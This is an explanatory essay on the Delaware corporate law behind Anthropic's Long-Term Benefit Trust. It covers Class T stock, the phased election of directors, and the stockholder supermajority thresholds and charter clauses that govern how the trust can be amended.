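# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the power of stockholders to amend it

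## Who controls a Delaware company and how its charter can be changed

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, is a for-profit company incorporated in Delaware. In 2023 it set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and who gain, in stages, the power to elect a majority of its directors. In its announcement, Anthropic said that AI may greatly harm or benefit people who have no contract with the company, and that ordinary company law pushes directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. The trust is meant to change whom the directors answer to.

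Anthropic also called the trust an experiment, and for that reason added what it calls failsafe provisions. These let large enough majorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. How far the trust can restrain Anthropic's investors or executives depends on these provisions, and understanding them requires knowing a few rules of Delaware law.

### Stockholders, directors and executives

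Stockholders own a Delaware company but do not run it. Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts the company's business under the direction of a board of directors. The board controls the executives, because section 142 lets the bylaws or the board set the terms on which officers hold their posts. The chief executive hires and manages everybody else.

Stockholders vote on only a few matters. They elect directors, normally once a year, under section 211 in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter. They vote on changes to the charter, the founding document that the company files with the state. They also vote on a sale of all or substantially all of the company's assets, under section 271 in the *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* subchapter. These powers do not let a stockholder order a chief executive to delay a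 product or cancel a contract.

Stockholders can replace the directors. Under section 141(k), holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote in board elections can remove any director, with or without cause. If the directors serve staggered terms, stockholders need cause unless the charter provides otherwise. Unless the charter forbids it, section 228 allows holders with enough votes to act by written consent, without a meeting or prior notice to the other stockholders.

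A stockholder majority that objects to a chief executive can press the board to dismiss him or her, and can install a new board if the old one refuses. This is the most direct power stockholders have over the chief executive. But whoever elects the directors cannot overrule a particular decision. They can only replace the people who made or tolerated it, and they must learn of the decision in time for that to matter.

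### Stock with different votes

Section 151, in the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter, allows a company to issue several classes of stock with full, limited or no voting rights. Investors in young companies usually buy preferred stock, which carries terms that ordinary, or common, stock does not. The charter spells out these terms, such as a right to receive dividends before common stockholders do or a prior claim on the assets if the company dissolves. Preferred stock may also convert into common stock.

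Each share has one vote by default, but section 212(a) lets a charter give a share more or fewer votes. Where a charter does this, every majority in the statute means a majority of votes rather than shares. A stockholder's voting power can therefore be very different from its ownership stake. In *Colon v. Bumble Inc* (2023), the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears company and trust disputes, observed that insiders who add a class of non-voting stock can keep control regardless of their economic stake.

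Section 141(d) lets a charter give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors. Suppose a company has five directors, and its charter lets the holders of 100 nearly worthless shares elect three of them. Those holders control the board even if everybody else's shares are worth billions. The other stockholders cannot remove the three directors without cause, because section 141(k) reserves that vote to the class that elected them. Under section 223, if one of the three resigns, the other two choose the replacement unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise. Anthropic's trust holds this kind of stock, called Class T.

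### How a charter changes

Section 242 of Delaware's corporation law sets the rules for amending a charter. The board must first adopt a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable, then put it to the stockholders. Holders of a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote must approve it. The company then files a certificate with the state, and the amendment takes effect. If the resolution reserved the right, the board can still drop the amendment after the stockholders approve it, until the filing takes effect.

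A charter amendment needs a majority of all outstanding votes, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. With 100 million votes outstanding, an amendment that wins 45 million to 15 million fails. Stockholders also cannot formally propose an amendment themselves; the board must do it. This usually matters little, because stockholders can elect a board that will. But where a special class elects most of the directors, the other stockholders may have enough votes to pass an amendment but no board willing to propose it.

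Under section 242(b)(2), an amendment also needs a separate vote of any class whose powers, preferences or special rights it would change for the worse, even if that class has no vote on anything else. The Delaware Supreme Court reads this protection narrowly. In 2024 it ruled on an amendment that Fox Corporation's board had proposed in 2022 to shield officers from damages for careless decisions. Fox's Class A stock mostly has no vote, unlike its Class B stock. The court held that the right to sue officers over such decisions was not a power, preference or special right of the Class A stock, so the Class A holders had no separate vote. A right to elect three directors, which the charter gives to one class alone, seems much more likely to qualify for a separate vote.

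Under that default, Anthropic's trustees would have had a veto over any charter amendment that cut their power to elect directors. The failsafe provisions remove that veto once enough stockholders agree. Sections 102(d) and 151(a) of the Delaware Code's corporation law both allow a charter to make the rights of a class depend on outside events, including an action by "any person or body", provided that the charter clearly states how the event affects those rights. A charter could therefore give a class, from its first day, a right to elect directors that lapses when a stated share of the other stockholders vote to end it. On that reading, their vote would trigger a term the stock always contained, and ending the right would not require a class vote or a board resolution. A charter can also use this method to increase a class's power as years pass or as the company raises money.

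### Supermajorities

Under section 102(b)(4), a charter may also require a larger vote than the statute does. Section 242(b)(4) requires that same larger vote to alter or repeal such a clause, so a bare majority cannot avoid the requirement by deleting it first.

A supermajority rule lets a minority of votes block a change. If a change needs 75% of the votes, holders of more than 25% can stop it, and if it needs 85%, holders of more than 15% can. The strength of the rule therefore depends on who owns the stock as well as on the percentage in the charter. An 85% requirement gives little protection if three allied funds hold 90% of the votes, but a great deal if employees who support the arrangement hold 20%.

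Each new voting share a company issues also dilutes the existing ones. A company can issue only as many shares as its charter authorizes, and raising that limit requires a charter amendment. Section 242(d) makes this amendment easier to pass if the company's stock trades on a national exchange. Unless the charter expressly requires more, the votes for the increase need only exceed the votes against, so abstentions, which ordinarily help to defeat an amendment, don't count.

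### Bylaws and private contracts

The bylaws cover the internal running of the company and cannot contradict the charter. Under section 109, the voting stockholders can adopt and change the bylaws, and the charter can also give the directors that power. A special class of stock belongs in the charter, because a simple majority of stockholders could remove a protection that appeared only in the bylaws.

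Under section 218(c), two or more stockholders can also agree in writing on how to vote their shares. The agreement needs no board resolution, and the section does not require filing it with the state. It can matter as much as the charter, because stockholders who have promised to vote together may have the votes to reach or block a supermajority before anybody calls a vote. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code lets the company itself make contracts with its stockholders that restrict what it may do, but a term that contradicts the charter is unenforceable against the company.

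Anyone can read a company's charter, because it is on file with the state. Under section 220, a stockholder with a proper purpose can also demand the bylaws, contracts under section 122(18), and any agreement that the charter or bylaws incorporate by reference, though the company may attach confidentiality conditions. Members of the public have no such right.

### The public benefit corporation

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation when it created the trust. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names one or more public benefits that it will promote. Section 365, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain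 advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

The duty is loose, since a director satisfies it by making a decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Under the same section, an outsider's interest in the public benefit does not create a duty from directors to that outsider, so someone harmed by an AI system cannot use the section to claim that the board struck the wrong balance.

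Only stockholders can bring that claim, and Section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of stock. For a company worth $100 billion, a stock market listing lowers the required holding from about $2 billion to $2 million. Many more stockholders could then sue, but a judge applying so forgiving a standard will rarely second-guess the board. The law also requires the company to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its purpose.

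Under section 361, the ordinary rules apply to everything else. Stockholders elect and remove the directors of a public benefit corporation as they would in any other company, so they can replace directors who they think give the public interest too much weight. Even the public purpose has little special protection. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) subchapter had a section on the votes required for certain amendments and mergers, but the current version does not, so the ordinary amendment procedure can remove the purpose unless the charter demands more. Anthropic similarly said in 2023 that the form permits directors to consider the public but makes them accountable only to stockholders.

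### A trust without beneficiaries

Anthropic put director-electing stock in the hands of people with a different duty, which required an unusual kind of trust. In an ordinary trust, a trustee holds property for a beneficiary, who can go to court if the trustee misbehaves. English judges long ago decided that a trust is valid only if it has such a beneficiary. ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law* traces the rule to *Morice v Bishop of Durham*, where Sir William Grant held that "there must be somebody in whose favour the court can decree performance". Charities are exempt because the Attorney General enforces them.

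A purpose trust serves a stated aim and has no beneficiary. Section 3556 of Delaware's trust law allows one for any declared purpose, charitable or not, that is not impossible to attain. Some states are stricter. The Pennsylvania Statutes' section *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* bars enforcement after 21 years, a limit that Delaware's section does not have.

Someone must still be able to sue the trustees. Delaware's *House Bill No. 103*, which became law in August 2025 and applies to trusts whenever created, calls this person the enforcer. The trust document can name an enforcer. If it does not, or if the last enforcer resigns, the Court of Chancery appoints one. A person with a particular interest in the trust's purpose can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, but a general public interest is not enough. The document can also give one person the exclusive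 right to sue. Unless the document provides otherwise, each serving enforcer must also state in writing that they consent or do not object before the parties can modify the trust by agreement out of court.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design and draft the arrangement, report in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough can enforce the Trust Agreement, the contract that governs the trustees. The trustees' duty covers both profit and the public, but the parties who can sue over it are the company and its investors. Stockholders would have an obvious reason to sue trustees who neglected them, but it is harder to see who would sue trustees who had become too close to the company's management.

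### Permanence and correction

The simplest way to protect the trust would have been to require the trustees' consent for any change to it. Investors could not then remove it by buying enough stock, and executives could not get stockholders to remove it when a safety decision became expensive.

A Trust that stockholders could not amend would also have protected the trustees from everyone else. The trustees choose their own successors and have no money at stake, and stockholders cannot vote them out. If they became captured or negligent, or were wrong about what the mission required, they would keep electing most of the board of a very large company. A lawsuit would be a poor remedy, since courts are better at catching disloyalty than bad judgment. The Court of Chancery can modify or terminate a purpose trust in keeping with its purpose, but the Delaware Code (2023) lets the trust document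 exclude that power.

Morley and colleagues describe amendment by a stockholder supermajority as a failsafe against the trustees' actions and a safeguard for stockholders. Anthropic was more concerned about errors in the trust's design, reasoning that people rarely get something like this right the first time. It made the required supermajorities rise as the trust gained power because it expected that there would be more experience with the design by then and that the stakes would be higher.

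The vote required is the same whether stockholders have a good reason or a bad one. If they can remove trustees who have strayed from their purpose, they can also remove trustees who are doing their job, who will cost them more money. A high threshold helps only to the extent that some of the stockholders whose votes it requires would refuse to remove good trustees.

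## The trust's stock and its growing power to elect directors, 2021 to 2023

Seven former employees of OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. One of them, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had written most of OpenAI's charter, which commits that company to developing powerful AI safely. TIME reported in May 2024 that the co-founders thought AI as powerful as they expected would need new forms of governance, so from the start they rejected venture capitalists' usual advice to experiment with the product and leave the company's structure alone.

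### The problem the founders named

Anthropic's argument rests on externalities, the costs or benefits that a transaction has for people who never agreed to it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company or go elsewhere, but a family living downwind of its factory has no contract with it and cannot charge it for the smoke. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic argued that AI may produce externalities of unprecedented size, including national security risks, economic disruption and threats to humanity, as well as enormous benefits to health and safety. It added that law and social norms had not caught up with AI as they had with other hazardous industries. It expected the ordinary rules of corporate governance to serve outsiders less well as the effects on them grew.

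The interests of stockholders and the public can conflict over when to release a model. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that a company gains a clear economic advantage from having the best model on the market for longer, and that the longer safety researchers test a trained model, the more confident they can be in releasing it. Suppose another month of testing would lose Anthropic a large contract but slightly reduce the chance of a serious accident. Stockholders would bear the cost of the delay, while most of the people it protected would be neither stockholders nor customers.

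Becoming a public benefit corporation let the directors choose the extra month. Israel called this "a flexibility, not a mandate". The founders also wanted some influence over who became a director, since directors who are free to consider the public interest may still give it very little weight.

### The change in the company's stated purpose

Willison (2026), a software developer who compared the versions of Anthropic's charter on file in Delaware, found that the purpose clause in the 2021 charter committed the company to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". In every later version he looked at, up to 2024, the clause ends with "for the long term benefit of humanity" instead.

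The newer phrase is less specific about what counts as a benefit, and it adds a time horizon. Delaware law gives directors so much latitude in weighing any stated benefit that it is hard to think of a decision that one wording would allow and the other would forbid. The wording also matters for the trust, because the trust's purpose mirrors the company's. Both versions make developing advanced AI part of the purpose. A trustee could rely on the word "responsibly" to argue for delaying a model or never releasing it, but it would be much harder to argue from this clause that Anthropic should stop building advanced AI altogether.

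### From committee to trust

Anthropic planned something like the trust from the beginning. In 2021 it wrote a Long-Term Benefit Committee into the investment documents for its Series A round, an early sale of preferred stock to outside investors. The *Anthropic Report* (2024), compiled by Notice, a vendor of data on private companies, puts that round at about $125 million. Those investors accepted the committee when the company was small, two years before anyone could use its power to elect directors.

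The committee was not due to elect its first director until 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic looked for suitable members and had outside lawyers search the legal structure for weaknesses. The committee became the trust at the close of the Series C round in 2023, which raised about $450 million. Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T common stock and gave all of it to the trust. It also created a board seat for Series C and later investors, so they had their own director while the trust's share of the board grew.

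### How Class T stock works

Only the trust can hold Class T stock, which mainly gives it power over the board. The charter reserves some of the five board seats for directors elected by Class T. The trustees choose these directors by voting the stock, and each one generally has one vote on the board, like any other director. The trustees can remove a director they elected, while the other stockholders can do so only for cause.

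The trust also has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution. Morley and colleagues explain that its narrow powers exist to keep the trust under Delaware's courts and law. The other trustees decide how to vote the stock.

Class T gives the trust almost no financial interest in Anthropic. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the shares were few and their economic rights limited. Notice lists 1,000 Class T shares among about 760 million common shares. At about $30 each, the price of a preferred share in the Series D round of early 2024, the whole class would have been worth about $30,000. The trust cannot sell the stock or collect dividends on it. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which describes the prospectus for the 2026 listing, Class T has no economic rights and generally no vote on other stockholder matters.

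These limits prevent an investor from gaining a majority of the board by buying the Class T shares. They also leave the trustees with fewer ways to apply pressure than a large investor, who can refuse to join the next funding round or threaten to sell. The trustees have no money to withhold and cannot vote for the other directors.

Zach Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's charter from the State of Delaware and described it in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. He read one clause as keeping the trust's Class T stock in existence until the trust chose to convert it. He doubted this reading, partly because it seemed to conflict with the rules on amending the charter, and said he lacked the background to assess the document properly.

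Class T changes who elects and removes a majority of the board. It does not give the trustees or the public a new right to sue the directors. Anthropic pointed out that companies often pay directors in stock, which ties them to the stockholders. Trustees must have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the announcement does not extend this requirement to the directors they choose.

### The phase-in from one seat to three

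At first the trust could elect one of the five directors. This was to rise to two and then to three, a majority. Anthropic said it delayed the full power because it wanted time to correct an untested design and thought a young company works best with simple governance and few parties to consult. It expected checks on the company to matter more as the company matured and its effects on society grew.

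The charter's term for the moment when the trust gains its majority is the Final Phase-In Date. That date is the earlier of:

- the close of business on May 24, 2027; or
- eight months after the board determines that Anthropic has raised $6 billion in total.

The fixed date was exactly four years after Anthropic announced its Series C round on May 24, 2023. It fulfilled Anthropic's promise that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years even if fundraising stalled. The fundraising trigger could only bring the date forward.

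Reaching $6 billion in total fundraising brought the trust's third seat forward by two and a half years. By Notice's figures, Anthropic had raised about $1.6 billion before its Series D round and about $7.1 billion after it, so it crossed the threshold during that round, which it announced in late March 2024. These figures come from a vendor, but an error of several hundred million dollars in any one round would not change the result. The third seat was due eight months later, in November 2024. TIME, which had seen a copy of the incorporation documents, and AI Lab Watch both gave that date.

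They also agreed on July 2024 for the second seat. TIME linked that seat to a fundraising milestone that Anthropic had already passed. The trust's share of the board therefore rose from one seat in five to three within about four months.

| Seats the trust could elect | When it gained the right |
|---|---|
| One of five | 2023 |
| Two of five | July 2024 |
| Three of five | November 2024 |

Before the phase-in, other stockholders elected the directors in the seats that the trust later gained. In mid-2023 the board had four members: Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, who represented common stockholders; Luke Muehlhauser, who represented the Series A investors; and Yasmin Razavi, who had led the Series C round as a venture capitalist. The trust was to fill the empty fifth seat, then gain the right to elect the directors in Daniela Amodei's and Muehlhauser's seats. Preferred stockholders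 elect one of the other two directors, and holders of voting common stock elect the other.

The eight months begin when the board determines that the company has reached $6 billion, not necessarily when the money arrives. In early 2024 the trust did not control the board, so directors it had not chosen made that decision. A board that wanted to keep its majority could have put it off, though not beyond May 2027. The dates suggest that Anthropic's board acted promptly, because a majority in November 2024 requires a determination in about March, when Anthropic announced the round.

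The trust was due to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice until May 2024. For most of the first year, the trustees therefore had no director of their own to question executives or see board papers.

### Advance notice of major actions

Class T stock also gives the trustees a right to advance notice of certain actions, which Anthropic described in 2023 as those that "could significantly alter the corporation or its business". Morley and colleagues described them as key board actions that may materially affect the company's business or organization.

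Stein-Perlman identified one of them in the charter. From July 2024, Anthropic must give the trust five calendar days' notice before it sells or transfers stock carrying 50% or more of the total voting power. In practice this covers a sale of control, for instance to a larger technology company.

The trustees' right to notice is weaker than a right to consent, because they cannot block the sale. In those five days, though, they can ask the board to stop it and, if the directors they elected refuse, replace them. Five days could be enough if the trustees can act by written consent and already agree. The right was much weaker between July and November 2024, when the directors they could elect held only two of the board's five votes.

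The clause's 50% threshold is high enough that Anthropic could sell a single buyer 40% of the votes without warning the trustees. That buyer might then have more influence than any other investor, and could decide a stockholder vote to change the trust. Stein-Perlman thought he would have preferred a 2% threshold, but said he did not know how much it would burden the company. A threshold that low would apply to many ordinary funding rounds, though a five-day wait in each might be a small burden.

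### What the trustees cannot do

Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, and that the board would make the important decisions about advanced AI. In January 2026 the company still described the trust's job as selecting directors and advising the board and company leadership. Executives can decline the advice.

The trustees also cannot dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's account of the prospectus. They would have to persuade their elected directors to do it, or replace those directors with people who would. Each step takes time, and the new directors would still have to judge for themselves, because directors owe duties to the company and its stockholders and are not the trustees' agents.

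In November 2023 OpenAI's directors, who had no duty to increase profits for investors, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff. When Anthropic's investors and customers asked Israel about OpenAI, he said the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, partly because directors chosen by the trust owe fiduciary duties to stockholders. TIME concluded that these directors would in practice face much the same incentives as the rest of the board.

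Israel was reassuring worried investors, and his answer overstates what the law requires. Boards with ordinary duties to stockholders dismiss chief executives fairly often, and the directors of a public benefit corporation may also consider the public interest. His point is stronger for a dismissal that would destroy much of the company's value, because Anthropic's directors would have to balance the stockholders' loss against the harm they were trying to prevent.

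The board's voting rules also limit the trust's power. Under the March 2025 version of the charter, some decisions may need either the vote of the director elected by preferred stockholders or the votes of at least 61% of the serving directors. Three of five directors make up only 60%, so the trust's three directors could not make those decisions without at least one colleague. The decisions are listed in a separate contract, the Investors' Rights Agreement, so the charter alone does not show whether they include dismissing the chief executive.

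The 2025 charter also gives a chief executive who sits on the board a second vote when the directors are tied, unless he has a conflict of interest. If one of the trust's three seats were empty and the other four directors split evenly, the chief executive's side would win. He would almost certainly have a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but his second vote could decide a dispute over releasing a model. The trust's majority is therefore most useful when its seats are full and its directors agree.

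### The case Anthropic and its lawyers made

Anthropic argued that safety research depends on access to the most advanced models, which are expensive to build, and that it could push competitors to raise their safety standards only if it succeeded commercially. Morley and colleagues likewise argued in October 2023 that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. On this view, profit and public benefit usually align, and the trust is there for the rare occasions when they do not.

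Anthropic said the trust could, for example, make sure that the company's leaders had reason to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to protect them against theft by foreign governments, even if this meant a competitor reached the market first. The trustees would do this mostly by choosing directors with the right priorities long before such a decision arose. Anthropic also expected the board to benefit from the trustees' expertise.

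The argument depends on directors behaving differently when different people elect them. This is plausible, since a director who wants to keep the seat has a reason to care what the trustees think. But directors also work closely with executives and get most of their information about the company from them. After a few years on the board, a director whom the trustees chose for good judgment about AI could come to share the chief executive's view of most questions, and the trustees could respond by replacing that director only if they noticed the change.

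Morley and colleagues worked on the trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, so they are not independent. Their essay is good evidence of what the documents provide and what the company wanted them to achieve, but much weaker evidence that the trust would survive a serious dispute. They had no occasion to test whether it would, and they had some reason to expect that it would.

Morley and colleagues, who advised Anthropic, called the trust "a kind of modest experiment", and Anthropic said it was not yet ready to offer it as an example for others. Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor who also advised Anthropic, told TIME that to his knowledge nobody had tried anything exactly like it, and that even the best designs sometimes fail.

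Neither the announcement nor the essay specifies what result would show that the experiment had failed. Years without intervention by the trustees would prove little, because Anthropic did not expect them to intervene in ordinary business. It would be informative if the directors chosen by the trust accepted a large commercial loss for the sake of safety, but even then outsiders might not learn how the board had voted.

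Daniel Colson, who ran the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit research group, raised a more practical objection in TIME's report. Anthropic believed it had to keep up with the most advanced AI companies, and Colson doubted that any board could resist a large technology company's terms if the money ran out. He thought Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's but still insufficient, and wanted governments to impose binding rules. The trustees can choose directors who take safety seriously, but those directors will also need money for the next model, which Class T stock does not provide.

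## What the charter published in 2024 says about amending the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it wrote that "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent, but did not say how large. The charter that Stein-Perlman obtained from Delaware in June 2024 gives the percentages. These make the trust harder to change than he had feared, but some of the rules that matter most are in contracts he could not get from the state.

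### The argument before the numbers came out

Morley and colleagues explained in 2023 that the charter, the Trust Agreement and the main contracts between the trust and the company share one set of procedures for any amendment that could materially alter the trust or its rights. An amendment can pass in three ways:

- the trustees and the stockholders agree to it;
- the trustees and the directors agree to it, but only until the trust can elect a majority of the board;
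- a supermajority of stockholders votes for it, whatever the trustees think.

Anthropic expected to make most changes with the trustees' agreement. The time limit on deals between trustees and directors is sensible, because the two bodies no longer check each other once the trustees choose most of the directors. Without the limit, trustees could elect sympathetic directors and then agree with them to enlarge the trust's powers. Since the trust gained the power to choose most of the directors in November 2024, every important change has needed stockholders' votes.

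Before he had seen the charter, Stein-Perlman objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that nobody outside the company could judge a failsafe without knowing the percentages. If a few large investors held most of the stock, they might easily reach a supermajority. He added that they might never need to, because trustees who expect to lose their powers the first time they annoy investors may avoid doing so.

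He also treated Anthropic's silence as evidence, reasoning that publishing the percentage would have almost no downside for the company unless the figure was embarrassing. He did not claim that the trust should be as powerful as possible, and he accepted that somebody might need power over it in case it collapsed or acted illegitimately.

Readers who replied to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* disputed the title. One said the trust would be powerless only if investors could trivially stop it from doing its job, for instance by a simple majority, and put the chance of that below 5%. Others brought up OpenAI's board, which had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman but could not keep him out. The first reader answered that the board had failed only once, in particular circumstances, and that for days after the dismissal prediction market prices implied Altman might well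 not return. Another reader replied that the traders might simply not have known how much bargaining power Microsoft and the staff had.

A different reader thought Anthropic might be hiding strong provisions rather than weak ones, because investors had just watched OpenAI nearly fall apart and a public discussion of the trustees' power could have alarmed them. The charter has since made Stein-Perlman's inference from Anthropic's silence look weaker, at least for the numbers it contains. After reading it, he counted finding nothing bad as a small point in Anthropic's favor.

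### The Transfer Approval Threshold

The charter calls the required stockholder vote the Transfer Approval Threshold. Stockholders can reach it in either of two ways. In a *vote by blocs*, three groups must each approve the change: the founders, the Series A investors, and the holders of all other preferred stock that is "entitled to vote generally". In a *general vote*, all the stock with general voting rights counts together, and a much larger share of it must approve the change.

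AI Lab Watch quoted the definition in full. It sets these percentages:

| Stock that must approve | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Vote by blocs** (all three) | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| Other voting preferred | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| **General vote** | | |
| All stock with general voting rights | At least 75% | At least 85% |

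The other requirements rose, but the Series A requirement fell very slightly. The charter used to require a majority of that stock, and now exactly half is enough.

The share of founders' stock needed to approve a change rose in November 2025. If each of the seven co-founders held the same amount of voting common stock, four could have approved a change on behalf of their bloc before then. Afterwards it would take six, so any two could block it. The real holdings may be unequal, in which case a founder with a large stake could have much more influence than one with a small stake.

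The vote by blocs gives the Series A investors a veto, although their round supplied only a small part of the billions Anthropic had raised by the time Stein-Perlman read the charter. A commenter on the AI Lab Watch post listed among these investors Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a non-profit. The Series A investors accepted the trust's forerunner in 2021, so they are probably more sympathetic to the trust than later investors are.

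Their veto passes with the stock, however, so a fund that bought more than half of the Series A shares would acquire it. The founders' bloc, by contrast, counts only stock that the founders themselves hold. If a founder sells shares to an outside fund, those shares leave the bloc, and the other founders' shares make up more of it.

Employees who own voting common stock have no bloc of their own. Their votes count only in a general vote, so they cannot stop a change that the founders and the two groups of investors all support.

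The count leaves out the trust's own Class T stock, so the trustees have no vote on their own powers. This makes little difference to the total because the class is tiny. The count also leaves out a large amount of preferred stock that has no general voting rights.

### When the threshold rose

The threshold rose in November 2025, though some accounts of the charter give November 2024. The higher percentages apply from the first anniversary of the Final Phase-In Date, the date the trust gained its majority. The Final Phase-In Date fell in November 2024, as Stein-Perlman confirmed in the comments under his AI Lab Watch post.

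The last increase in the required supermajorities came a year after the trust's last seat. Anthropic had said in 2023 that the supermajorities would increase "as the Trust's power phases in", which suggests that the two would come at the same time.

For that year, the trust could elect most of the board while stockholders could still amend the trust by meeting the lower threshold. Anthropic may have wanted to give investors time to see how such a board behaved, and an easier way to undo the arrangement if they disliked it. The company and its lawyers had explained in 2023 why the threshold would rise, but they did not mention this delay.

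### An example with 100 shares

If Anthropic had 100 shares, 30 with no vote and 70 with one vote each, a general vote would count only the 70. A change to the trust would need 85% of those votes, or 59.5, so any group holding more than 10.5 could block it. Under the 75% rule that applied until November 2025, the change would have needed 52.5 votes, and a group would have needed more than 17.5 to block it.

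Because the charter leaves the 30 non-voting shares out of the 85% calculation, the owners of a little under 60% of the company can override the trust, and the owners of about 11% can protect it. If the charter counted all 100 shares, a change would need 85 votes. Only 70 shares can vote, so the trust would be safe from a general vote until some of the non-voting stock gained votes.

How the 70 votes are divided also matters. Suppose the founders have 14, employees 12, the Series A investors 8 and the other preferred stockholders 36. These invented figures illustrate how the two kinds of vote differ.

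| Group | Votes | Votes needed for approval by the bloc | Votes that can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 14 | 10.5 | More than 3.5 |
| Series A investors | 8 | 4 | More than 4 |
| Other preferred stockholders | 36 | 27 | More than 9 |
| Employees | 12 | No bloc | None |

A vote by blocs could succeed here with 41.5 of the 70 votes, if they came from the right stockholders. That is about 59%, far below the 85% needed in a general vote. The employees could defeat a general vote on their own, because their 12 votes are more than 15% of the total (10.5 votes), but they could not stop a vote by blocs.

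If only the Series A investors objected, they could stop a vote by blocs but not a general vote, where the other 62 votes would be enough. The founders could stop both. They have 14 votes, which leaves everybody else with 56, and a general vote needs 59.5.

On figures like these, investors who wanted to end the trust would need the votes of at least some founders. That protects the trust well against investors acting alone, but less well if the trustees are in conflict with the founders, several of whom run the company. The founders' bloc would then vote for the change, which would be blocked only if enough investors voted against the management they had invested in.

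### The vote of the board

AI Lab Watch reported that amending the charter's provisions on Class T stock, or its article on amendments, requires meeting the Transfer Approval Threshold and getting approval from at least 75% of the board. Delaware law would otherwise require only an ordinary board resolution.

On a board of five, 75% is 3.75, so four directors must agree. Once the trust has filled its three seats, there are only two other directors, so at least two of the three directors it elected would have to vote to weaken it. Two directors are enough to block the change, and the trust gained the right to elect two in July 2024.

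If a director elected by the trust seemed likely to support an amendment against it, the trustees could replace that director before the vote, provided they heard about it in time. But directors do not have to follow the trustees' wishes, and one who had concluded that the trust was harming Anthropic could vote in good conscience to change it.

The requirement that four of the five directors approve an amendment, in addition to a stockholder vote, is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier description of a failsafe that worked "without the consent of the Trustees". If the trustees can choose three directors and tell them to refuse, they can block the amendment. Stein-Perlman thought the description was "odd and misleading" if it referred to this process. One commenter on his AI Lab Watch post asked how stockholders could call a vote to undo the Class T stock once the trust had its three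 directors.

Anthropic's announcement was meant to show that the trust was independent, so the company had little reason to exaggerate stockholders' power over it. Its outside lawyers, who drafted the documents, described the failsafe in the same way. It is more likely that the failsafe operates through a document other than the charter than that both descriptions are wrong. Stein-Perlman suggested that this document is the Trust Agreement.

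### The conversion clause

If he read them correctly, two other clauses protect the trust further. Under the conversion clause, the Class T stock lasts until the trust decides to convert it. Under the other, Anthropic cannot take away the holder's powers while the Class T stock exists. Together, they would mean that no stockholder vote, however large, could end the trust's power without the trustees' consent.

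Stein-Perlman's reading of the clause contradicts the article on amendments, which allows changes to the Class T provisions when enough stockholders and directors approve. It would also leave the failsafe with no purpose. He called the reading "crazy" and suspected that he had misunderstood the clause in the context of the whole document. He was still confused about the clause when he returned to it in the comments.

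Reading the clause that protects the holder's powers as itself open to amendment avoids the contradiction. The clause is one of the Class T provisions, so stockholders and directors who met the requirements for amending those provisions could amend it too. Until they did, it would bind the company. Delaware courts treat a charter as a contract and prefer an interpretation that gives every part some effect, which favors this reading over one that makes the amendment rules pointless. This reading also fits Anthropic's own account better.

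Even on this narrower reading, the clause is important. The rules on the board's composition are in a separate article, which Stein-Perlman did not list among those that need the Transfer Approval Threshold. At first he thought this was a loophole. Anthropic could, for example, have amended that article to enlarge the board from five seats to nine and let other stockholders elect the four new directors. The trust would have kept its right to elect three directors but lost its majority.

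Delaware's separate class vote might not have prevented this, because the Class T stock would still have had all the seats it was promised. After a closer look, Stein-Perlman concluded that the clause forbidding Anthropic to disempower the stock's holder does prevent it. If a court read these few lines very strictly, the charter would contain hardly any failsafe, but if it read them loosely, the trust could lose control of the board without a supermajority vote.

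### Amazon and Google

Stein-Perlman originally worried that Amazon and Google might together control enough stock to override the trust. In May 2024, TIME asked Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, whether this could happen. He said it could not, because neither company owned voting shares, so they could not elect directors or count toward any supermajority needed to rewrite the trust's rules.

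Israel said the same of the Series B stock, much of which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought before it collapsed. A person familiar with the matter told TIME that Amazon and Google each owned less than 15% of Anthropic.

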